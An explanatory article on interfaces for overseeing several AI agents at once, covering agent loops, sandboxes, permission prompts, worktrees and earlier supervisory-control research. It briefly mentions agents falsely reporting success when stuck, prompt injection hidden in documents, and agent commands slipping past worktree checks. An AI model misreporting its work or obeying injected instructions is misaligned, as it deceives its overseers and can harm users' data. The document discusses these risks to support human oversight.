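# Interfaces for directing multiple AI agents, and how agent tools spread from programmers to general users

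## What directing several AI agents involves

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result and moves on to the next step, often working for minutes or hours without a person watching. One person can therefore start several agents and move between them. How well this works depends partly on the agents and partly on the interface, meaning the screens, notices and controls the person uses to assign tasks and receive the results.

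Suppose a shop owner starts three agents. She gives the first a folder of photographed receipts and asks for an expense report. She gives the second her scattered notes on suppliers and asks for a draft report. She gives the third the code for the shop's website and asks it to fix the contact form, which has stopped working. An hour later, the expense report is ready. The agent writing the supplier report stopped after ten minutes with a question about which of two price lists is current, and it is still waiting for an answer. The website agent is still working, but it is redesigning the form's layout when the problem is the address the form sends messages to.

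*Cowork* (2026) introduced an office agent from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its examples include ordinary office jobs, such as making a list of expenses from screenshots and drafting a report from notes.

### The agent loop

All three agents run the same cycle, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out for Codex, the coding agent of the company OpenAI. For the expenses agent it goes roughly like this:

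1. The owner types her instruction. Software around the model adds it to a longer text, the prompt, which also lists the tools the model can call, the folders it can write to and the rules for asking permission.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a list of the files in the receipts folder.
3. The software runs that command and adds the result, a list of image files, to the end of the prompt.
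4. The model receives the whole prompt again, now with the file names in it, and requests the next step, such as opening the first image.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a message without a tool call. The loop then stops and control returns to the person, whether the message is a report of finished work or a question. The report agent could not continue until the owner answered, so it did nothing for fifty minutes.

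The programmer Simon Willison described a real run of this kind in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (2026). He asked the agent which of his recent blog drafts he had not yet published and which were closest to ready. It searched his files, found 46 drafts, made 44 web searches against his site and recommended three pieces. One was an upgrade guide that was already in another project's documentation and that he had never meant for the blog. Willison caught the mistake because he knew where the guide belonged.

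The prompt grows with every pass, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the prompt nears that limit, the software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can disappear when this happens. This loss alone can cause an agent that began correctly to make mistakes later.

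### Harness, session, trace, sandbox and permission prompt

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that a language model is not by itself an agent, since it has no loop, no memory from one call to the next and no means of acting. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) proposes a stricter definition with four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that does not rely on the model following instructions. The last condition addresses a known failure, in which an agent hits an obstacle and falsely reports success. In de Macedo's view, telling the model not to do this is the weakest control, and ordinary code that checks the real state of the files is a better one. The definition is one researcher's proposal, and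 people still use the term loosely, but it separates what the model contributes from what the product around it contributes.

A session, which Codex calls a thread, is one continuous run of one agent on one task. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result of a session to a file, so a person can resume, rewind or copy the session. A new session starts without the conversation from any other session, so what the owner told the expenses agent about her business does not, by default, reach the agent drafting the supplier report.

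The trace is the part of this record that a person can read, including the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) points out that studying traces takes up some of the time saved by delegating, but users who ignore them lose the chance to correct the agent. In its study, eight people looked up facts about what an agent had done. Each question took them an average of 145 seconds with an existing viewer and 90 seconds with the paper's redesigned display. The group was small, but even at 90 seconds per question, checking one fact about each of fifty steps would take 75 minutes, probably longer than most people would spend.

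Two devices limit what an agent can do. A sandbox is an environment in which the agent cannot reach some files, programs or networks. A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. If the user refuses, the harness passes the refusal to the model as the result of its tool call, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed, according to Anthropic. For most actions, many products now replace the user's approval with an automated check.

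A sandbox restricts only some of what an agent can do. Bolin notes that the one in Codex applies only to the tool that runs shell commands, so tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* states that isolation in the company's office agent protects the user's computer but does not change what the agent can do with the access the user has granted. The expenses agent, for example, cannot open the owner's other folders, but it can still damage the receipts in the folder she shared with it.

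### The five jobs of the interface

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly run coding agents side by side. Most commonly, they ran three sessions at once, which can be compared with fan-out, the older estimate of how many machines one person can keep usefully busy. All 14 described the extra work of coordinating and monitoring several sessions. The researchers identified five practices from these accounts: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. The software has five jobs, which partly overlap with these practices: assigning work, keeping agents from interfering with each other, showing their state, bringing questions to the person, and returning results for review.

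To assign work, the developers broke large goals into separate tasks and told each agent which files mattered, what constraints applied and what would count as success. Nine of them kept reusable instructions for this. The shop owner wrote only that the contact form needed fixing, so the agent had to guess what was wrong with it. The design of the interface also affects how people assign work. Claude Code has a control screen that lists several sessions with their states and lets a person start, steer, stop and review them. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* explains that every prompt typed into the main box of this screen starts a new session. A correction typed there would therefore start another agent instead of reaching the one that needs it.

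Agents can interfere with each other when they change the same files. Eleven of the 14 developers divided their tasks to prevent this, and one who had let work overlap in the same code found that reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Programmers can also give each agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the code, and Claude Code's control screen normally does this before a session edits anything. Worktrees rely on git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. Without git or a configured substitute, sessions write directly to the same files, and Anthropic advises against running agents on them in parallel. The website probably has this protection, but the receipts and supplier notes, the sort of material non-programmers bring to an agent, probably don't.

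The same screen gives each session one of six labels: working, needs input, idle, completed, failed or stopped. Anthropic provides no label for an agent that is working steadily on the wrong thing, and it is hard to see how the software could assign one without information about what the person really wanted. The website agent would appear as working. A one-line summary beside the label is drawn from the session's own output, so the owner would read something like "updating form layout" and would notice the mistake only if she already knew the layout was fine.

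The interviewed developers missed errors and requests for clarification more consistently than other signals from their agents. Several learned that an agent was waiting only when they happened to click on its window. Claude Code lists waiting sessions near the top of its screen, colours them yellow and can send a notification. The owner could answer the report agent's question about price lists from the session list. For a permission prompt she would have to open the full session, which takes longer but shows her the surrounding work.

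Returning results means giving the user the finished file or code change, an account of what the agent did, and some way to undo it. Claude Code ends a background job with a report on what it did and where the work is. It also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic cautions that these copies cannot undo actions on remote systems. If the website agent had already published its new layout to the live site, restoring the files on the owner's computer would not bring the old page back.

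A good interface helps with some of these jobs more than others. Long and colleagues built a planning tool and a status dashboard and tested them with 16 developers. Each developer worked for 20 minutes on one set of six small coding tasks with the tools and on another set without them.

| Measure | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (self-rating, 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
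| Success in redirecting agents (self-rating, 1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the last was not, though with so few participants, the test could have missed a modest gain in control. Still, the pattern fits the shop owner's case, where a dashboard would have let the owner help the report agent within a minute or so but done little about the website agent. The experiment also left out code review, so it gives no evidence on whether people who handle more agents check the results as well as people who handle fewer.

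### Chatbots, agents and lead agents

A chatbot returns text and leaves the action to the person. Asked how to total a column of expenses, it explains the formula, and the user types it in and sees at once if the sum looks odd. An agent opens the spreadsheet and changes it, and the user sees the outcome. Users may no longer be able to tell from the window which kind of system they are using. In Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, every conversation starts as a chat, and the model begins to work on files when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork* suggests giving the agent tasks where several files go in, a file comes out and the user already knows what a good result looks like. The last condition depends on the user, since the owner knows what a good result looks like for her expenses but not for her website's code.

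She also coordinates the three agents herself. She could instead give one instruction to a lead agent, which would divide the task and assign the parts to subagents. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, sessions that a person starts from the control screen report to that person, while subagents report to the agent that started them. The person then reads the lead agent's account of the subagents' work. Claude Code's control screen does not give subagents their own rows, so three rows may represent many more than three agents.

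### Who builds, who deploys and who oversees

Responsibility for an agent's work falls into three roles. A builder either makes the agent, by training the model or writing the harness, or uses an agent to make software. Making an agent and using one to make software take very different skills. The shop owner is a builder in the second sense once an agent changes her website for her. A deployer puts an agent to work in a particular setting and decides which files, accounts and permissions it gets. An overseer follows the agent's work, answers its questions, reviews the results and stops it if necessary.

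In the shop, one person deploys the agents, oversees them and builds software with one of them. A larger organisation divides these roles. On Cowork's company plans, an administrator can decide whether employees may use automatic approval, and the organisation can require a person's approval before the agent changes anything in a connected service. Employees still have to judge each request. Anthropic tells users to watch the work closely when it involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

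A person overseeing agents may not know enough to do it well. When Cowork launched, its help page advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in a web page or document. Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who do not program. The shop owner can check an expense total against her receipts, but if the website agent added a line of code that copied her customers' messages to a stranger, she could read the whole trace and still miss it.

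## Earlier research on one person supervising several machines, 1978 to 2025

Long before language models existed, engineers were studying people in the shop owner's position, supervising undersea vehicles, chemical plants and robots. Much of what they found applies to any machine that runs by itself for a while and then needs a person.

### Supervisory control and levels of automation

In supervisory control, a person gives occasional instructions, and a computer runs the machine in between, using its own sensors to adjust what it does. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed ways for people and computers to share the work of operating underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. No robot of the time could do one-off jobs on the seabed alone, so the practical course was to add some computer help to remotely operated machines and leave the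 planning to people. *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* (Brooks and Sheridan) described a system of this kind, called SUPERMAN, in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a job and the machine carried out the well-defined subtasks.

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale of ten levels for how much a computer does without the person. Later researchers usually give it in a shortened form, roughly like this:

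| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2 | The computer lists the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards |
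| 8 | The computer acts and tells the person only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without involving the person |

A permission prompt corresponds to level 5. An agent that edits files freely and reports at the end works at level 7.

A single number is too coarse for most systems, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The expenses agent, for example, could read every receipt and sort the costs without asking, get the owner's approval for which costs count as business expenses, and then fill in the spreadsheet by itself.

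The model gives designers a vocabulary, but its predictions of what people will do are less reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agreed with a fellow researcher that these predictions can differ frustratingly from what happens in real operating environments. They wanted the field to move away from constrained, artificial experiments.

### Bainbridge's argument about the work left to people

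Parasuraman and his co-authors pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that the change could be for the worse. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over if it fails. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection. Two duties usually remain, monitoring the system and taking over from it.
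2. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of how the plant works also fades, and people build it up mainly by acting and seeing the results.
3. Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to step in has no time for this.
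4. Monitoring is hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.
5. The plant uses a computer because it makes some decisions better or faster than a person. The operator cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

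Operators therefore have to step in when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but automation has removed the everyday practice that would have prepared them. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. She cited studies of vigilance and of the difference between new and experienced operators, but expressed only "some concern" that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

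Parts of the argument also depend on time pressure, and Bainbridge acknowledged that people can be impressive problem solvers without it. An agent that has stopped to ask about price lists does no damage while it waits, so the shop owner can take an hour to look into it. The point about fading skill applies better to the shop owner, who may be slower to spot a wrong total after a year of letting an agent do her accounts. Bainbridge's question about whether an unskilled person can do the monitoring at all applies to the website. She thought that the person monitoring a complex process has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or displays.

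Her remedies included letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She also mentioned a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. A person who redoes an agent's work to check it is in much the same position.

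### Fan-out

Bainbridge's operators typically had one plant to look after. Twenty years later, robotics researchers wanted to know how many machines one person could handle. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed an estimate they called fan-out. It needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how much attention it then needs to get going again. (Olsen and Goodrich preferred to speak of interaction effort, since much of it happens in the user's head and is hard to time.)

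Suppose an agent works usefully for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. The whole cycle takes 24 minutes, of which the person is occupied for 4, or one sixth. Six such agents would therefore fill all of her time:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (20 + 4) / 4 = 6

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) reached the same figure another way in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. While one agent runs for 20 minutes, the person can interact with five other agents for 4 minutes each. Including the first agent, that makes six, so the formula can also be written as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one.

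In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested a simpler version that divides the time a machine is active by the interaction time. If the agent stands still while the person deals with it, this gives 20 / 4 = 5. The answers of six and five are compatible because the person is looking after six agents, but at any moment one has stopped for her attention and five are running.

All of this assumes that the machines are alike and do not depend on each other. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues checked whether each machine could run long enough for the person to attend to all the others. Say the expenses agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of its owner's attention, the report agent runs for 10 and needs 4, and the website agent runs for 20 and needs 10. The report agent will sometimes sit idle, because it can only run for 10 minutes and the other two together take 15 minutes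 of the owner's time. Putting the three agents' average times into the formula gives a fan-out of about four, even though the owner can't keep all three of these running.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. In one competition, eight people raced for prize money, each with 18 robots available. On average they kept 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a route around nearby ones. With fewer obstacles in the maze, people kept an average of 9.1 planning robots active. Fan-out therefore depends on the task as well as the machine, and a figure from easy tasks will be too high for hard ones.

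Neglect time also depends on trust. The researchers first tried to measure it by letting a robot run on its own and timing it until it reached its goal or got stuck. This overestimated how long people left the robots alone. Users often foresaw a dead end and stepped in early, or gave the robot only short trips because they doubted it could manage longer ones.

The equation fitted the results fairly well, except when people could barely keep one robot going. The simulated robots never crashed, so users probably trusted them more than they would have trusted real ones.

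A higher fan-out is not always an improvement. When Olsen and Wood slowed the simplest robots to half speed, the number that people kept active rose from 1.2 to 2.5, because a slow robot takes longer to hit something. Similarly, an agent that takes 40 minutes over a job it could do in 20 has a higher fan-out but is no more useful.

### Waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that the original formula assumes no delays. In practice, a drone that needs help may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

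fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the earlier example waits 2 minutes before the person gets to it, the result is 20 / (4 + 2) + 1, or about 4.3 instead of 6. The correction treats waiting time as time that takes up the person's attention. That is reasonable when she has failed to notice a stopped agent, but it perhaps lowers the result too much when she is busy with another agent, since the formula already includes that work. Cummings and Mitchell presented the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could actually control.

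In their experiment, twelve people, most with some flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waiting times lowered the estimated capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software the operators used.

The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, but its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the result suggests a risk in designing control screens, since a display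 that takes up the user's attention can make her slower to notice a stopped agent.

Cummings and Mitchell also cited earlier studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. A person running six agents in the example would be busy all the time. To stay near 70%, she could run only about four, even with no waiting.

### Long reviews and missed mistakes

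Reviewing an agent's work is part of the interaction time, and longer reviews bring the estimate down quickly. These figures keep the 20 minutes of unattended work and change only the attention that follows:

| Attention per cycle | Fan-out with no waiting | Fan-out with a 2-minute wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 21 | 7.7 |
| 4 minutes | 6 | 4.3 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 2.7 |
| 20 minutes | 2 | 1.9 |

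The table also shows how the measure can mislead. Someone who glances at each result for a minute appears able to handle 21 agents, but the formula does not account for what she misses. Even four minutes would be enough to check only two or three facts about an agent's work at the faster pace in the AgentGUI study.

Neglect time has a similar weakness, because someone has to judge when performance has dropped too far. Olsen and Goodrich described a robot that gets steadily closer to its target while heading into a dead end it will have to back out of. The robot appears to be doing well if performance is measured by distance to the target, just as the website agent would appear productive.

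Olsen and Goodrich divided interaction time into choosing which machine to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do and telling it. They suspected that working out the situation was the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. Software can select the machine that needs help, but the user still has to understand what has happened to it. Giving instructions also takes time, so a robot that needs a long, precise specification before it starts may run longer unattended and still take more of the person's time overall. The same is true of an agent that needs a very detailed brief.

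### The Shneiderman–Maes debate

Fan-out researchers assumed that people would want to hand work over to machines, but interface researchers were still arguing about that in 1997. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) announced a debate at CHI 97, a conference on human-computer interaction. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland argued for direct manipulation, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for software agents, and Jim Miller of Apple refereed.

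Direct manipulation means pointing at or dragging visible objects in small, reversible steps whose effects appear at once. Dragging a file into a folder is an example. Shneiderman thought such interfaces were easier to understand, predict and control, and that users should stay responsible for what their computers did. CHI 97 (1997) said in a press release that agents work autonomously, but most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

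Maes argued that people had more information and more tasks than they could handle one click at a time, and that many of them were not computer experts. Direct manipulation requires the user to start every task and monitor everything. An agent could instead learn a user's habits and interests, act without waiting for a command, and take over some routine work. She saw agents as an addition to a good interface that the user could still operate directly.

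The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears, and concerns how much a program should do without an explicit command. Krishna, who teaches the debate at the University of Washington, asks his students whether the two views really conflict. Shneiderman's case is strongest where the user can see and undo each step, and weaker for a job like sorting several hundred receipts, which the user doesn't want to do step by step.

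The argument has come up again with language models. Zhou (2025) argues in *OrchVis* that direct manipulation quickly becomes infeasible with several agents, because the effort of coordinating them grows with their number. Zhou proposes that another agent coordinate them, with a display of goals and conflicts for the person in charge. The paper includes no user study, so it does not show that people keep enough control this way.

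### Mixed-initiative interfaces

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz looked for a way to combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open, estimated the likelihood that the user wanted to arrange a meeting, and could then help with the calendar. His principles included accounting for uncertainty about the user's goals, asking the user when a question would settle an important doubt, choosing the right moment to step in, and making it easy to stop or correct the program.

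At the centre is a calculation of expected value. If p is the probability that the user wants the help, then:

value of acting = p × (value if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if the user does not)

The program makes the same calculation for asking and for doing nothing, and chooses the option with the highest value. Suppose the values are these (the numbers are invented):

| Option | User wants the meeting | User does not |
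|---|---|---|
| Schedule it | 10 | −20 |
| Ask first | 8 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

At a probability of 50%, scheduling the meeting is worth −5 points, asking is worth 3 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the program should ask. With these values, it should do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 90%, and act above 90%. If the user could easily undo an unwanted meeting, so that the penalty was 5 points instead of 20, the program could act above 60%.

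The harm from an interruption depends on what the user is doing. If she is busy and the value of asking a question is 3 points lower, the original program should do nothing until the probability reaches 50% and act without asking above 75%. It then asks less often and acts on weaker evidence. In a patent application filed in April 1999, Horvitz described a program that could either act automatically or suggest an action and wait for the user's approval.

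It is hard for a program to estimate what the user wants, how much a mistake would harm her and how busy she is, and a poor estimate of any of these can lead it to act when it should have asked. Horvitz's example also involved only one program and one user. Three agents that each decided separately when to ask could still send the shop owner three questions at the same moment. If she has begun to approve requests without reading them, asking her has the same result as acting without asking, but also interrupts her.

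## Programmers begin to run several coding agents at once (2025)

Horvitz's meeting program helped only with the email the user had open. The first widely used language-model tools for programmers worked on a similarly small scale. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. These tools did not run unattended, so programmers had no reason to use two at once.

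### From suggested lines to whole tasks

The startup Cognition announced Devin as "the first AI software engineer" in 2024, but most of the tools that programmers went on to run side by side appeared in 2025:

| Date in 2025 | Release | Where the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Claude Code (preview) | The programmer's terminal |
| 16 April | Codex CLI | The programmer's terminal |
| 16 May | Codex (cloud version) | A separate cloud environment for each task |
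| 19 May | GitHub Copilot coding agent | GitHub's cloud |
| 20 October | Claude Code on the web | Anthropic's cloud |
| October | Cursor 2.0 | A code editor, with local or remote copies of the code |

A terminal is a window for typing commands, and an agent running in one can use most of the programs a programmer uses. Willison (2025) noted on the day of Claude Code's release that it could change code, run the tests and try again. Anthropic reported in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that in early testing the tool finished some tasks in one pass that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more.

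The cloud products further separated the programmer from the work. GitHub (2025) let users assign one or more issues (written reports of bugs or wanted features) to Copilot as they would to a colleague, and Copilot tagged the user when the result was ready for review. In July, GitHub added a page for starting several tasks and following their progress (*Agents page for Copilot coding agent in public preview*, 2025). An OpenAI manager told reporters that the company's engineers treated Codex like a morning to-do list (VentureBeat, *OpenAI launches research preview of Codex AI software engineering agent for developers*).

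### Waiting for the first agent

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) reports that a task usually took between 1 and 30 minutes. That is too long to sit and watch but often too short to get absorbed in something else. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, a guide to the tool, reports that many of the company's engineers ran several agents at once instead of waiting. They made three or four copies of a project in separate folders, opened each in its own terminal tab and started an agent in each. Then they went through the tabs in turn, checking progress and answering permission requests.

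Others gave the same reason. Nitin (2025), in *Git Worktrees give you a free dev team*, complained of having to wait for one agent to finish reorganising the login code before starting another on the database. Li (2026), in *Parallelize Coding Agents with Git Worktrees*, estimated from personal experience that running agents in parallel made him two to three times as productive. There were probably other motives too. *How we're shipping faster with Claude Code and Git Worktrees* (2025) reports that engineers at the software company incident.io were running four or five agents at once by June 2025. It also mentions an office leaderboard of Claude Code use and a technology chief who urged staff to spend his budget on it.

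More sessions help only if the programmer can keep up with the results. *OpenAI Codex* (Willison, 2025) reports a wait of about 8 to 10 minutes for a set of changes. For a 9-minute wait, the fan-out formula gives four agents if each review takes 3 minutes and two if each takes 9.

In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) recalled doubting that a second agent would help when he could hardly review the output of one. He changed his mind for certain tasks. Research questions produce no code to keep, small repairs carry little risk, and code built to his own detailed specification is easier to check because he has already decided what it should do. He still reviewed only one significant change at a time.

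Armin Ronacher, creator of the web framework Flask, told Gergely, who writes a newsletter for engineers, in *New trend* that he ran parallel agents less than he used to because he could review only so much. Gergely had heard of success only from senior engineers, and suggested that they were already used to following several people's work and being interrupted. richstone, in *git worktrees with parallel agents in practice*, objected that most tasks finish too quickly for parallel work to be worthwhile, and that switching every five minutes is exhausting. These accounts all come from people who chose to write about their habits, so they are better evidence of why programmers tried running agents in parallel than of how well it works for programmers in general.

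### What went wrong in the terminal tabs

Programmers running agents in several terminal tabs had no overview of them. In *Building Agent Navigator*, Suraj describes switching between tabs to find out which agent had asked for permission, and whether it was the one reorganising old code or the one adding a feature. He thought that with five agents, this switching used up most of the time they saved.

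Claude Code's default settings made this worse by requiring approval for any action that might modify the user's system. An agent could stop within its first minute and wait while the programmer was looking at another tab. Anthropic suggested setting up terminal notifications. Willison sometimes turned approvals off entirely when he was confident that no malicious instructions could reach the agent. This avoids the wait, but the programmer loses the chance to stop a harmful command.

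Suraj built an app that sorts agents into idle, working and needing input. The app has to infer each agent's state from its log and terminal. If an agent has called a tool and its log has not grown for five seconds, the app treats it as probably waiting for approval. A slow test could also keep the log from growing, so the app searches the terminal for the text of permission prompts as well. Separate control screens, including Conductor and OpenAI's Codex app, later took over much of this tracking.

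Even with a better list of sessions, agents could still edit the same files. To deal with this, programmers turned to worktrees, a feature git had offered for about ten years. Emacs Redux's *Working with Git Worktrees in Magit* (2026) is by a programmer who had never needed worktrees until coding agents began creating them.

### Two agents editing one file

Suppose a programmer wants two changes to the shop's website, a 10% discount and a $5 delivery charge. Both affect the same line in a file called basket.js:

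`total = price * quantity`

If both agents work in one folder, the delivery agent may change this line while the discount agent is testing its own change to it. The discount agent then sees a failure it did not cause and may try to fix it by deleting the delivery charge. Even if both agents finish, their changes are mixed together in the folder and are hard to review or undo separately.

With worktrees, as Anthropic documents them for Claude Code, the same job goes like this:

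1. The programmer types `claude --worktree discount`. Claude Code creates a new folder with its own copy of the project and a new branch, which is a separate line of saved changes. By default it starts from the project's main version.
2. In another terminal, she types `claude --worktree delivery`. There are now three copies of basket.js, one in the main folder and one for each agent.
3. Each agent prepares its copy. A new worktree contains only the files that git tracks, so the agent has to install the project's software libraries again. Private settings files are missing too, unless the programmer has listed them for copying.
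4. The discount agent changes its line to `total = price * quantity * 0.9`. The delivery agent changes its line to `total = price * quantity + 5`. Each tests its own version without seeing the other's.
5. Each agent saves its change to its own branch.
6. The programmer merges the discount branch into the main version, which works. When she merges the delivery branch, git finds that both branches have changed the same line, and stops to ask which version to keep.

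Neither version is right, because the shop wants both changes. For two items at $20 each, the total is $41 if the discount covers only the goods and $40.50 if it also covers delivery. She has to decide which it should cover, but the worktrees have still helped, because she can decide with two finished, tested changes in front of her.

### What worktrees leave unsolved

A merge can also succeed but produce a broken program. Say one agent changes the website to store prices in cents, while another writes a sales report, in a new file, that treats prices as dollars. Both agents' tests pass, and git combines the branches without reporting a conflict because the agents changed different lines. The report then lists a $20 item at $2,000.

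*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes four kinds of conflict distinguished in research on merging. In a textual conflict, the edits overlap. In a syntactic conflict, the combined file breaks the rules of the programming language. In a build conflict, the parts no longer fit together into a working program. In a semantic conflict, the program runs but does the wrong thing. An ordinary git merge checks for textual conflicts. Rerunning the tests after the merge may reveal the others if a test covers both changes.

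Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* advises engineers to give parallel sessions tasks that touch different files, and to run tasks that share files one after another. This would have avoided the clash in basket.js but not the one over dollars and cents. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Parallel subagents*, list a case closer to the second clash, in which two tasks each decide the same unsettled data model. To avoid that clash, the programmer would have to choose between dollars and cents before starting either agent.

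*AgenticFlict* (2026) examined textual conflicts in pull requests, which are proposals to merge a branch, from five coding agents. It found that both the frequency and the size of conflicts varied between agents, with a particularly clear difference between Copilot and Codex. The agents themselves may not be the cause, though, because people may give them different kinds of work. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) notes that earlier research had mostly judged agents' changes one at a time and neglected what happens when agents work on shared code simultaneously.

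Worktrees also separate only files. Aident AI's *How to Run Parallel Claude Code Agents With Git Worktrees* warns that agents may still share databases, outside services and ports (the numbered addresses through which programs accept connections). If two agents each start a test copy of the website on port 3000, the second copy may fail to start, or one agent may test the other's version. If one agent renames a column in a shared test database, the other's code can stop working even though its files haven't changed.

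Worktrees also have smaller drawbacks. Trigger.dev's *We ditched worktrees for Claude Code. Here's what we use instead* cites a Cursor user whose two worktrees took up 9.82 GB for a project of about 2 GB. The separation is also incomplete. Claude Code blocks its editing tools from changing the main copy, but its worktree checks do not track every file that a command writes, so an agent could still overwrite something there with an ordinary copy command. If the programmer tells one agent not to ask again about a command, Claude Code by default normally applies that permission in every worktree of the project.

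### A separate cloud machine for each task

Cloud agents each get their own computing environment as well as their own files. OpenAI (2025) gave each Codex agent its own container, an isolated environment loaded with the user's code and the software it needs. According to ITPro's *GitHub just unveiled a new AI coding agent for Copilot*, Copilot's agent starts a virtual machine, copies the project onto it and sends its changes to a draft pull request. Two such agents can both use port 3000 without conflict because each environment has its own ports.

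| Possible problem | One shared folder | Worktrees | Separate cloud machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents overwrite each other's edits | Yes | Mostly prevented | Prevented |
| Test programs compete for a port | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents change the same local database | Yes | Yes, unless each has its own | No |
| Agents change the same outside service | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can reach it |
| Edits conflict at the merge | Edits are already mixed | Yes | Yes |
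| Designs are incompatible | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows do not improve, since the work still has to come together in one program.

A cloud machine also limits the damage an agent can do to the programmer's own computer. Willison sent riskier tasks to Codex in the cloud, where the worst outcome he expected was a leak of source code, most of which he published anyway. At launch, OpenAI cut the agent off from the internet while it worked, but from 3 June it let users turn access on, so the protection also depends on their settings.

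In exchange, programmers had less control. They had to reproduce their working set-up in the cloud, and the first version of Codex gave them no way to correct an agent during a task, so an agent that misunderstood the request could spend its full half hour on the wrong thing. By October, Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025) offered separate cloud environments and let programmers correct an agent during a task. Willison (*Claude Code for web*, 2025) saw it as Anthropic's answer to Codex and to Jules, Google's similar agent.

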